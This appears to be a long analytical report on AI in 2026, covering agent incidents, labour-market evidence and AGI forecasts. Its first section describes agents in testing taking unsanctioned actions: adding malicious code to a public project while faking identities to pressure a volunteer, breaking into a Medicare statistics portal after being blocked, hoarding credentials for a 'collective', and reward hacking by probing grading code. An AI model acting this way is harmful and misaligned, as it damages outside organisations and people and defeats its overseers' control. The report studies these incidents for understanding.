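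AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. To find out the most the models could do, it deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure a volunteer to approve it. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* notes that no agent broke out of AISI's test environment. AISI's technical report, quoted by Willison (2026), does not establish how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people.

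The Australian case is unusually informative because nobody had asked the agent to hack anything. On 18 June an internal OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine. When a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, blocked its access to some information, the agent found an unauthorised way in. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent read aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records. The deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor".

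OpenAI had identified the breach by 12 August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox for tip-offs from the public (Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*). OpenAI said it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts" (ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in October. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the email (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*).

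### What the agents did and did not do

These cases show that agents can spend days on something nobody requested, work together on it, and affect organisations outside the laboratory. METR's time horizon measures one agent working alone, so it leaves out some of what happened at OpenAI. When the agent that started the main message board had nearly used up its budget, it passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task, and the work continued. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some milestones that even a very long-lived agent probably could not have reached alone. By 13 July, however, the group had not found a general way to fool the scoring program.

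The agents showed little sign of having an aim that would outlast the test. Nearly everything they did can be traced to the task they had been given or to its score. New agents did rebuild the message board after OpenAI erased the old one, but they had none of the old messages. That suggests that copies of the same model share a tendency to act this way, rather than that a plan survived the shutdown. A shared tendency is still a problem, because stopping one group of agents doesn't change how the next group will behave.

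The cases also do not show that a model can keep running outside its developer's infrastructure. OpenAI's agents ran commands on outside computers, but the model ran on OpenAI's computers. Anthropic found that none of its models had copied itself elsewhere.

There is less evidence on whether the agents would resist shutdown. AISI ended all its runs within an hour of the first alert. At OpenAI, agents that lost access to Hugging Face noted the error messages, and some waited. Others had volunteered for experiments that they expected to end their own runs, which is hard to reconcile with a general drive to keep running. But no one told the agents about a shutdown in advance and watched how they responded, so the incidents barely tested whether they would resist one. METR's agreement with OpenAI also excluded the question of whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

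### Score-seeking, carelessness or ends of their own

OpenAI's main explanation is reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. It re-examined a training run that had contributed to the internal model and found that agents had increasingly probed for hidden files and grading code, and that training had reinforced this. METR had also caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating in its time-horizon tests. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier calls such conduct "genie behavior", which suggests granting a wish in a way the wisher would not have wanted.

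Score-seeking doesn't obviously explain why some agents gave up their own chance of a good score to help others. OpenAI thinks these agents carried over habits from training in which agents work in teams. That is plausible, but outsiders can't yet confirm it, because METR's investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigators to be able to trace misbehaviour to specific training runs.

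Anthropic puts more weight on human error, calling its own incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Unsolvable tasks, missing monitors and an internet connection that nobody knew about all support this view. So does a later OpenAI experiment, in which using ChatGPT's normal harness and instructions cut a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than 100-fold. But human error does not explain why the agents took the opportunities it gave them. OpenAI's agents had clear instructions about which method to use, and Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that its target was real. Some of AISI's agents went out of bounds even though they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

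The best evidence that the agents had goals of their own is their loyalty to what they called the "collective". Some stopped reasoning about their own tasks and gathered access and credentials that might be useful to the group. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, called the incident "a major warning shot" in a personal essay on Planned Obsolescence, and thinks it might be the last we get. But access and allies help with almost any goal, including getting a high score, so an agent can seek them without having a goal of its own. Anthropic saw no evidence of such a goal in its runs. Habits learned in training, combined with lax test conditions, can account for nearly everything in the reports. Whatever the explanation, the organisations whose systems the agents entered would have faced much the same damage.

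### Why the incidents don't give a rate

| Case | Runs launched or searched | Runs known to be involved | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Tens of thousands | About 700 | Hugging Face detected the intrusion, and an OpenAI alert later led to its source |
| Anthropic | 141,006 | 6 | Anthropic searched old records |
| AISI | 122 | 10 | A security alert went off during testing |
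| Medicare | "Billions" | 1 | OpenAI searched old records |

AI agents took unsanctioned actions in one in 12 of AISI's runs, while Anthropic found break-ins in one in 23,500 of its own. The first rate is nearly 2,000 times the second, mostly because the organisations set up their tests differently and counted different things. AISI's rate also varied by model. Going by its figures, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, and the other five models in none of 44. The runs weren't independent, because one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

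The timing of the reports is also misleading. The Medicare breach happened before the attack on Hugging Face but became public two months after it, because the attack had prompted OpenAI to look. A cluster of disclosures in the summer and autumn of 2026 may therefore reflect more searching as well as more misbehaviour. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned in the summer that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. The disclosures are just as likely to understate misbehaviour as to overstate it, since the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions themselves.

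Outsiders mostly learn what the companies choose to publish. By October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents, but only a few incidents have been described in detail. The Straits Times reports in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) that OpenAI's review covers agent testing back to November 2025 and costs more than $500,000 a day. Calculating an incident rate would require both a complete list of incidents and the number of comparable runs without one, and OpenAI removed some of the relevant quantities from METR's report. Australia is considering compulsory incident reporting, which OpenAI says it would welcome.

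### Pauses after the incidents

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an incident database, also mentions a temporary halt in training. Anthropic's post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), describes a narrower pause of several weeks in its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments. AISI stopped all related evaluations and disabled internal access to the most capable models.

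OpenAI locked away the internal model and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), the pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI says the work on safeguards caused significant cost and delay to its research. These measures were voluntary, and each company decided for itself when it was safe to resume.

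Kwon told the Australian hearing that OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during training tests. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that this allowed the company to notify the New South Wales government of another hack within 48 hours, compared with 12 weeks in the Medicare case.

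## Evidence on jobs and productivity

An AI agent can break into a company's servers without being able to do the job of anyone who works there. Whether AI displaces workers depends on how well it does the tasks in their jobs, how much more their employers produce with it, and whether those employers then need fewer people. So far, studies have measured large effects on tasks, smaller effects on output, and even smaller effects on employment.

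### How well AI does paid work

OpenAI's GDPval tests models on 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations whose work is mostly digital. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025, *GDPval*). A task takes an expert about seven hours on average. In one, an account manager at a medical-equipment company has to prepare a quote for a customer (Brand and Burnham, 2026, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*). Other experts compare the model's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which. Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first results, matching or beating the professional 47.6% of the time.

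The Remote Labor Index (RLI), from the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests AI systems on 240 whole projects, most of them from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. One asks for an animated advertisement for a tree-care company, and another for a floor plan with realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median project took 11.5 hours of work and cost $200, while the average was 29 hours and $633. Three people judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the freelancer's. When the test came out in October 2025, the best system succeeded on 2.5% of projects and would have earned $1,720 out of a possible $143,991. More than a third of the AI systems' submissions were incomplete.

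Scores on both tests have since risen a great deal. The RLI figures up to July 2026 come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the November figure comes from a Dutch news article, Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?*

| Test | Date | Best model | Work at least as good as a professional's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | October 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% |
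| GDPval | February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 74% |
| RLI | October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| RLI | February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| RLI | July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| RLI | November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

In February 2026 the best score was 74% on GDPval and 4% on RLI, probably mainly because the tests cover different kinds of work. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing tasks, which a model can deliver as text or office files. RLI has more design, video and sound projects, partly because evaluators must be able to judge each result by looking or listening, and AI has been much weaker at these. Project length seems to matter less than one might expect. According to the Center for AI Safety, models do no worse on RLI projects that took people longer, so METR's time-horizon method doesn't work on this test.

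Better test conditions also explain part of the rise in RLI scores from 2.5% to 15.8%. Brand and Burnham report that the first runs had a one-hour limit and little of the relevant software. By July, models had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised their work before they submitted it. The latest jump is harder to explain this way. In the November ranking, Fable 5.1 scored 17.9% and its successor 41.3%, and with 240 projects the margin of error is only about six points either way. The Center for AI Safety describes the score as doubling every three months. That fits the period as a whole, but the score can double only once more because the maximum is 100%.

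Checking an agent's work still takes a lot of effort. The Center for AI Safety tried an automated judge, which gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, while human evaluators gave it 6.3%. For the bathroom project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake its picture, and anyone who opened the actual 3D model would have seen that it was malformed. A client who replaces a freelancer with an agent also has to catch such problems.

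A 41% success rate can also cut costs by much less than 41%. Suppose a client tries the AI first, at a cost of $150 (the spending limit for Fable 5 in the July tests), and hires a freelancer if it fails. For a $633 project, the expected cost is 150 + 0.587 × 633, or about $522, a saving of 18%. For a $200 project, it is about $267, which is more than the freelancer's price. Many attempts would cost less than the limit, but the calculation leaves out the client's time.

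Both tests supply complete instructions, and the model can't ask the client questions or get feedback on a draft. Patwardhan and colleagues found that scores on GDPval fell when they gave models less context. Brand and Burnham think that even near-perfect scores would change jobs more than eliminate them, with workers spending more time delegating and checking, as programmers already do. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI needed done for its own work. None of them met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its capabilities index, though Epoch is only one employer.

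### Trials with software developers

Most productivity studies are about programmers, who took up AI early and whose work leaves detailed records. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025) estimated that AI was writing 29% of new Python functions in the United States.

In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), programmers had to write a simple web server as quickly as possible, and those with the AI assistant GitHub Copilot took about 56% less time. In a later METR trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues gave 16 developers 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for five years on average, and randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. Developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI.

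The two results are compatible. Generated code helps a lot when someone is starting from nothing, but a person who knows a large program well can often make a change faster than they can explain it to a model and check the result. Before the METR trial, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Their error is a good reason for caution about Anthropic's staff polls, in which people estimated much larger gains.

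METR started a follow-up with newer tools in August 2025 and reported on it in *We Are Changing Our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Developers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took about 4% less. METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved, because many developers held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, so the tasks on which AI helps most were the most likely to be missing. A randomised trial needs people who are willing to work without AI, and they are getting harder to find.

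Researchers can avoid that problem by following a whole company, though they then lose the random assignment. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) studied 802 developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. The developers went on to make 2.09 times as many pull requests (proposed changes to a shared program). The AI-written changes were larger than the others, with a median of 66 lines compared with 41, so the developers weren't simply splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

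By the end of the study, the total number of pull requests was 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. According to He and colleagues, the company kept up "by routing work around human review rather than by reviewing faster". Counts of pull requests don't measure how many faults got through, so they can't establish whether this was efficient or careless.

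### Why gains shrink between code and software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) follows the gains from AI tools through to finished products. It combines the public records of more than 100,000 developers with data on when each used AI tools, and compares users with similar developers who didn't use them. Tools that complete a line of code raised coding activity by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the gain to 140%, and agents that work on their own brought it to 180%.

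According to a summary by MIT Sloan, where Demirer works, this 180% gain led to 50% more projects but only 30% more releases. The trade publication LeadDev puts the increase in releases at 20% and the increase in lines of code at 741%. By either account, most of the gain disappears before software reaches users. In four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use.

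They explain this by weak links, meaning that the slowest stage limits the whole process. Somebody still has to decide what to build, review the code, fit it into the existing product and take responsibility for releasing it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. If the work that AI speeds up and the work it doesn't start out equally important, that elasticity gives

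output = (½ × AI-assisted work^(−3) + ½ × other work^(−3))^(−1/3).

If AI-assisted work increases by 180% and other work stays the same, total output rises by 24%. Even if AI-assisted work became infinitely fast, output would rise by only 26%. The equal weights on the two kinds of work are a guess, but the result is close to the 20% to 30% increase in releases reported in the two summaries.

Kwa's estimate that agents had more than doubled researchers' output at Anthropic assumes that code and other work can substitute for each other fairly easily. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 and equal weights, the same formula implies that the eightfold rise in code would increase output by only about 26%. The true figure could be higher, because Anthropic's researchers may well organise their work around agents better than the average developer does. Other work will also limit output less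 if models get better at reviewing and at deciding what to build, which is why progress on these judgement tasks matters so much for employment.

### How automating a task affects demand for people

Higher productivity doesn't necessarily mean fewer jobs, because cheaper products sell in larger quantities. Suppose a web-design firm spends ten hours on each site, half on code and half on working out what the client wants. It charges $50 an hour and sells 100 sites a year, so it needs 1,000 hours of human work a year. AI then takes over the coding at almost no cost, and competition lowers the price of a site from $500 to $250.

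If the lower price raises sales to 150 sites, the firm needs only 750 hours of work, a quarter less than before. This is likely where customers already have about as much as they want, since a business that needs one website won't buy three just because the price has fallen.

If sales rise to 300 sites instead, the firm needs 1,500 hours and has to hire, even though AI does half of the old job. Sales can grow this much if the high price had kept out many customers, such as small shops that could not afford a website. In this example, employment grows only if halving the price more than doubles sales.

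How AI affects pay depends on which part of a job it takes over. If AI does the routine part, people who are good at dealing with clients become more valuable. If it does the part that took years to learn, many more people can do what is left, and wages may fall even as the number of jobs rises.

More automation also makes it harder for extra sales to save jobs. If a later model handles all but one hour of each project, the price falls to $50 and the firm has to sell 1,000 sites to keep the original 1,000 hours of work. If the model needs no help at all, designers get no work however many sites the firm sells. So if AI raises employment in an occupation for a while, that is weak evidence that it will keep doing so as agents become more autonomous.

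### What has happened to freelancers

Freelance markets should react early to AI because clients can stop placing orders without dismissing anyone. Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA followed 49,610 freelancers on Upwork through about 2.26 million contracts, from January 2021 to March 2026. According to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026), demand in the categories most exposed to language models fell by about 7%. A freelancer's education, job history and ratings became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who got hired, while the hourly rate became more useful. This resembles the case in which AI takes over the skilled part of a job and leaves people competing on price.

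More recent figures are worse. *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (Huxiu, October 2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that entry-level postings on Upwork fell by 29.3% in the first half of 2026. The whole market fell by 19.1%, so entry-level postings fell by about 13% relative to the market. Some of the general fall may have nothing to do with AI, but Upwork's managers told investors that AI was hurting contracts of $500 or less, where clients can most easily use a chatbot instead. The number of contracts for generative AI and creative production grew by 90% in a year while their average value fell by 13%, so total spending on them rose by about 65% (1.90 × 0.87).

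Other sources are more positive. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a joint study with Upwork from November 2026, found that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. Both companies have an interest in reporting this, though the finding is consistent with simple work disappearing while complex work grows. In PYMNTS's *The Wage to Wallet™ Index*, a September survey of digital freelancers, 45% reported more work than a year earlier and 15% reported less. The survey presumably missed people who had already given up freelancing, which would make the result too favourable. Clients had asked 28.7% of those surveyed to lower their rates because AI could do the work for less, and had asked 36.6% to fix or finish something AI had produced.

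### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence on employees comes from monthly payroll data on millions of American workers from ADP, a payroll company. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University use it to track the employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI against that of people the same age in less exposed ones. They compare jobs within the same firm to remove the influence of anything that affects the whole firm, such as falling sales.

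The first version of the study, in August 2025, found a 13% relative decline in employment since late 2022 among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. The August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, puts their employment 19% below that of young workers in less exposed occupations. This gap compares employment in the two groups and doesn't measure how many jobs were lost. For example, it would be 19% if young people's employment grew by 10% in the less exposed occupations and shrank by 11% in the most exposed, since 0.89/1.10 is about 0.81. The gap can also open without any dismissals, if employers hire fewer beginners.

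Remote work is a rival explanation. Jobs that AI can help with are mostly desk jobs, which people can also do from home. Beginners learn a lot from sitting near experienced colleagues, so a firm whose staff work remotely may prefer to hire people who already know the job, or may move junior work to cheaper countries. The comparison within firms doesn't remove this effect, because remote work changes some jobs in a firm much more than others. The timing is some evidence against this explanation, since remote work spread in 2020 and the gap opened after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, although firms could have taken a few years to change how they hire. The 2025 paper also reported that the pattern appeared in occupations that people can't do remotely. AI is probably part of the cause, but payroll data alone can't show how large a part.

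If the effect were both large and general, more graduates should be out of work, but an analysis by Wu found no spike in graduate unemployment. Both findings can be correct. Suppose a fifth of young workers are in the most exposed jobs. A 19% shortfall in those jobs would equal 3.8% of the age group. If three-quarters of the people affected found other work, unemployment in the group would rise by just under one percentage point, which ordinary economic fluctuations could easily hide. The unemployment rate also doesn't measure whether those who found other work are in worse jobs than they would otherwise have had.

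### How far the data lag behind the technology

Most firms still don't use AI. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of US firms using it rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, based on the same Census Bureau question. At that pace, half of all firms would be using it by early 2031, though it could happen sooner because adoption of new technology often speeds up partway through. But using AI can mean anything from one employee with a chatbot to a department run by agents, and only the second would be likely to displace many people.

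Employment data also describe older systems than the ones now on sale. The Upwork study ends in March 2026, when the best published RLI score was about 4%. The best score rose to 15.8% in July and 41.3% in November. Even the August payroll update mostly reflects hiring decisions managers made months earlier, based on tools they had already tried. Patwardhan and colleagues call measures such as adoption and growth "lagging indicators", and point out that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy.

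These data are therefore good evidence that AI had not caused mass unemployment by the summer of 2026, but they can't show what effect models from that autumn will have once firms have reorganised around them. The capability tests do cover the newest models, but they leave out customers, colleagues and the consequences of mistakes, which have limited the gains in software so far.

Some groups already have good reason to worry about work. Freelancers who do small, well-defined jobs have lost orders, and people starting out in exposed occupations very probably have fewer openings than they would have had otherwise. For everyone else, the worry is about the next few years, and the jump in RLI scores makes it more reasonable than it was at the start of 2026. If displacement spreads, the first sign will probably be falling employment among experienced workers in exposed jobs. The 2025 payroll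 study found that employment in this group had held steady or grown.

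## Surveys and forecasts, and how earlier ones turned out

How soon much more capable AI systems arrive will partly determine how much changes in the next few years, both at work and in who controls AI. Published forecasts range from 2027 to the end of the century, but they seldom concern the same event. Most come from surveys of researchers, panels of experts and experienced forecasters, or small teams that build mathematical models.

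### Surveys of AI researchers

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, describes the fourth round, which came out in September 2026 but uses answers from December 2024. The main question asked when there would be "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Taken together, the researchers gave this a 50% chance by 2042. The equivalent year was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023, so the expected wait has shrunk from 45 years to 18.

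AI Impacts also asks when machines will be able to do every occupation, and the 50% year for that was 2098. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every occupation, yet the two dates are 56 years apart. The gap was wider in 2023, when Korzekwa and colleagues reported 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations. The researchers who run the survey don't know why the gap is so large. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains that different participants answer the two questions, so nobody has to reconcile the answers. Both questions are about what machines could do, and employers may not use them for it until long afterward.

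The headline year also depends on how analysts combine the answers. Each respondent gives three years, each paired with a probability. Analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and then pool the curves. Both steps require judgement calls, as Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* Suppose half the respondents are certain that the event will happen before 2035 and the other half are certain that it will happen after 2090. The average probability that it will have happened by any given year between those dates is 50%, so any of those years could serve as the "median".

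AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses and analysed 1,580 responses. Staff at frontier companies are probably under-represented, because their employers now publish less at these conferences. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that such surveys may attract researchers who are unusually optimistic about what AI can achieve. The answers are also old, since respondents gave them two months before the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a time horizon of one hour.

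Respondents to the same survey also estimated how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the average was 18%. These estimates are opinions about something without precedent and cover no specific period, so they are weak evidence about the next five years.

A newer but much smaller survey shows how much a looser definition matters. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in October 2026 about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22% said it already existed and another 24% expected it within two years. Yet 52% thought AGI required a fundamental breakthrough.

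### Panels and forecasting sites

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting competitions. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives results from April and May 2026. Here AGI means a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

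The median expert date is 2050, and the superforecasters' is 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median member of each group considered 80% likely. Removing that assumption makes the dates later. The experts' conditional forecast gives a 50% chance by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 turns these into 40% and 60%, so the unconditional 50% date falls somewhere around 2057. (This is only approximate, because the published medians come from different people's answers.)

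The Institute asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI existed, not when it would exist. Agreement could come later, or never if members dispute the definition. In 2025, the Institute reworded a result from a similar question after critics objected, according to a discussion of *Introducing LEAP* (2025). The average expert had predicted that 23% of the panel would choose a "rapid" scenario as the best match for the world of 2030, which isn't the same as giving that scenario a 23% chance.

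Forecasting sites have the same difficulty with definitions. Metaculus combines probabilities that anyone can enter. Its long-running question about the first general AI requires the system to assemble a model car, so the forecast date depends partly on progress in robotics.

### Forecasts from mathematical models

The AI Futures Project, which Daniel Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI, forecasts narrower milestones. An Automated Coder is an AI that a leading AI company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. A company with a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would rather rely on it alone than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually every task, so it could automate all white-collar work.

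The team's basic method is to extend a measured trend until it reaches the level a milestone requires. Choosing that level takes a lot of guesswork. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his estimated doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the milestone forward by about six months (log₂3 × 4).

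By August the team was saying perhaps no finite time horizon would be enough. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, prefer to extrapolate "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Uplift of 1 means no help, so they estimate how quickly uplift minus 1 doubles. If AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast and the excess of 0.5 doubles every six months, uplift reaches 3 after a year. Uplift is closer to what they want to predict, but the method relies on people's estimates of their own speed, which have been badly wrong before.

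### How much of the spread comes from definitions

| Forecast | Event | Condition | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, answers from December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | Science continues undisrupted | 50% by 2042 |
| Same survey | Machines can do every occupation | Science continues undisrupted | 50% by 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agree that AI outperforms strong professionals at non-physical work | It happens before 2100 | Median 2050 |
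| Same panel, superforecasters | Same | Same | Median 2047 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI can replace all human researchers at an AI company | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Likely during 2027 |
| Same team | AI can do all white-collar work | Presumably the same | 35% to 65% before 2028 |

The answers to two questions in the same survey are 56 years apart, so wording alone can move a forecast by decades. But definitions don't explain all the disagreement. The Institute's AGI and the AI Futures Project's TED-AI are fairly similar, yet forecasts put the median date for AGI at 2050 and the chance of TED-AI arriving before 2028 at about 50%.

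That gap seems to come mainly from disagreement about whether AI will accelerate its own development. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers. They largely agreed that agents would get better at coding, then mathematics and eventually AI development, but disagreed about what happens once AI develops AI on its own. Someone who expects each improvement to speed up the next can predict TED-AI soon after SAR, whereas someone who expects bottlenecks may put decades between them.

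### The revisions of November 2026

On 10 November, five days after METR's report on Anthropic, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a SAR in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development by much. Their probabilities for TED-AI before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. In August, Kokotajlo had put the chance of a SAR before 2029 at 50%. Lifland moved further, from a median of about 2030 to 2027, according to Zvi.

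Lifland and colleagues took METR's findings to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. In August, the chance of a speedup that large by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one. They then kept only the simulated futures that matched the new figure, and the median date for a SAR in those was February 2027. The date was later when they also required the futures to match a 1.2-times speedup in May.

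They also made forecasts with simpler methods. Extending the recent trend in "research taste", the ability to choose promising experiments, gave July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research Claude automates gave late 2027, and extending staff reports of uplift gave mid-2028.

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them start from data about Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues call METR's report the biggest single source for their revision. Without it, their August forecasts and the mid-2028 result would still suggest a SAR within a few years, but the case for 2027 would be much weaker.

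When a measurement is this surprising, the measurement itself may be wrong. Suppose the chance of a true speedup of at least 1.7 was 4% beforehand. Suppose also that METR would report such a figure 60% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false. After the report, the chance that it is true is

(0.04 × 0.6) / (0.04 × 0.6 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 0.2.

The 60% and 10% are invented, and anyone who had little confidence in the August model should start above 4%. But METR would not have been surprised by an overall change of pace of only 1.3, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that would let outsiders choose better numbers. Keeping only the futures that match 1.7 treats an uncertain estimate as a fact. Lifland and colleagues also tried to find out why their model had been wrong but could not reach strong conclusions.

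Many others were surprised too. Cunningham and colleagues report that in August 2025, experts and superforecasters gave only an 8% to 20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029. According to Zvi, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during 2026.

### Christiano's estimates and more cautious responses

Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and recently joined OpenAI's board. Speaking for himself in Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence (systems much better than people at almost everything) within a year if development doesn't slow. He put the risk of an AI takeover in the same period nearer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly higher if developers go at full speed.

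In a lecture in Toronto, Christiano also said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (BetaKit, *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*, 2026). The introduction to *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026) describes his estimate as roughly a coin flip if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. These numbers are reasonably consistent. A one-third chance of superintelligence within a year, multiplied by a one-half chance of losing control of it, is about 17%, which is "significantly more" than 10%.

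Zvi thinks that shorter forecasts are justified but that some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and objects to treating full superintelligence in that year as the baseline. Patel expects superintelligence by 2030 (*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, 2026). Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May that there was a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites tentative extrapolations in which AI automates research projects lasting months by mid-2028.

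In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil, another AI researcher, gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives over 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. Patel found that the two agreed on a good deal, including that even a 20% chance is high enough to require serious planning.

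The alarmed statements in November rested on less new evidence than their number suggests. Many responded to the same report, and they came from a small circle of people. Mother Jones notes that Christiano and METR's Ajeya Cotra are married. It also reports that even within this circle, most people consider disaster more likely in a few years than in a few months. OpenAI's research found only a small rise in the pace of its models, and Naam's comparison with real tasks gave critics another reason to doubt the earliest dates.

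### Forecasts that were too early

Researchers have been too optimistic about general AI since the field began. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of its founders, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue did not beat the reigning champion, Garry Kasparov, until 1997. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within twenty years. That deadline passed in 1985. I. J. Good's deadline for a machine better than people at every intellectual activity passed at the end of 2000.

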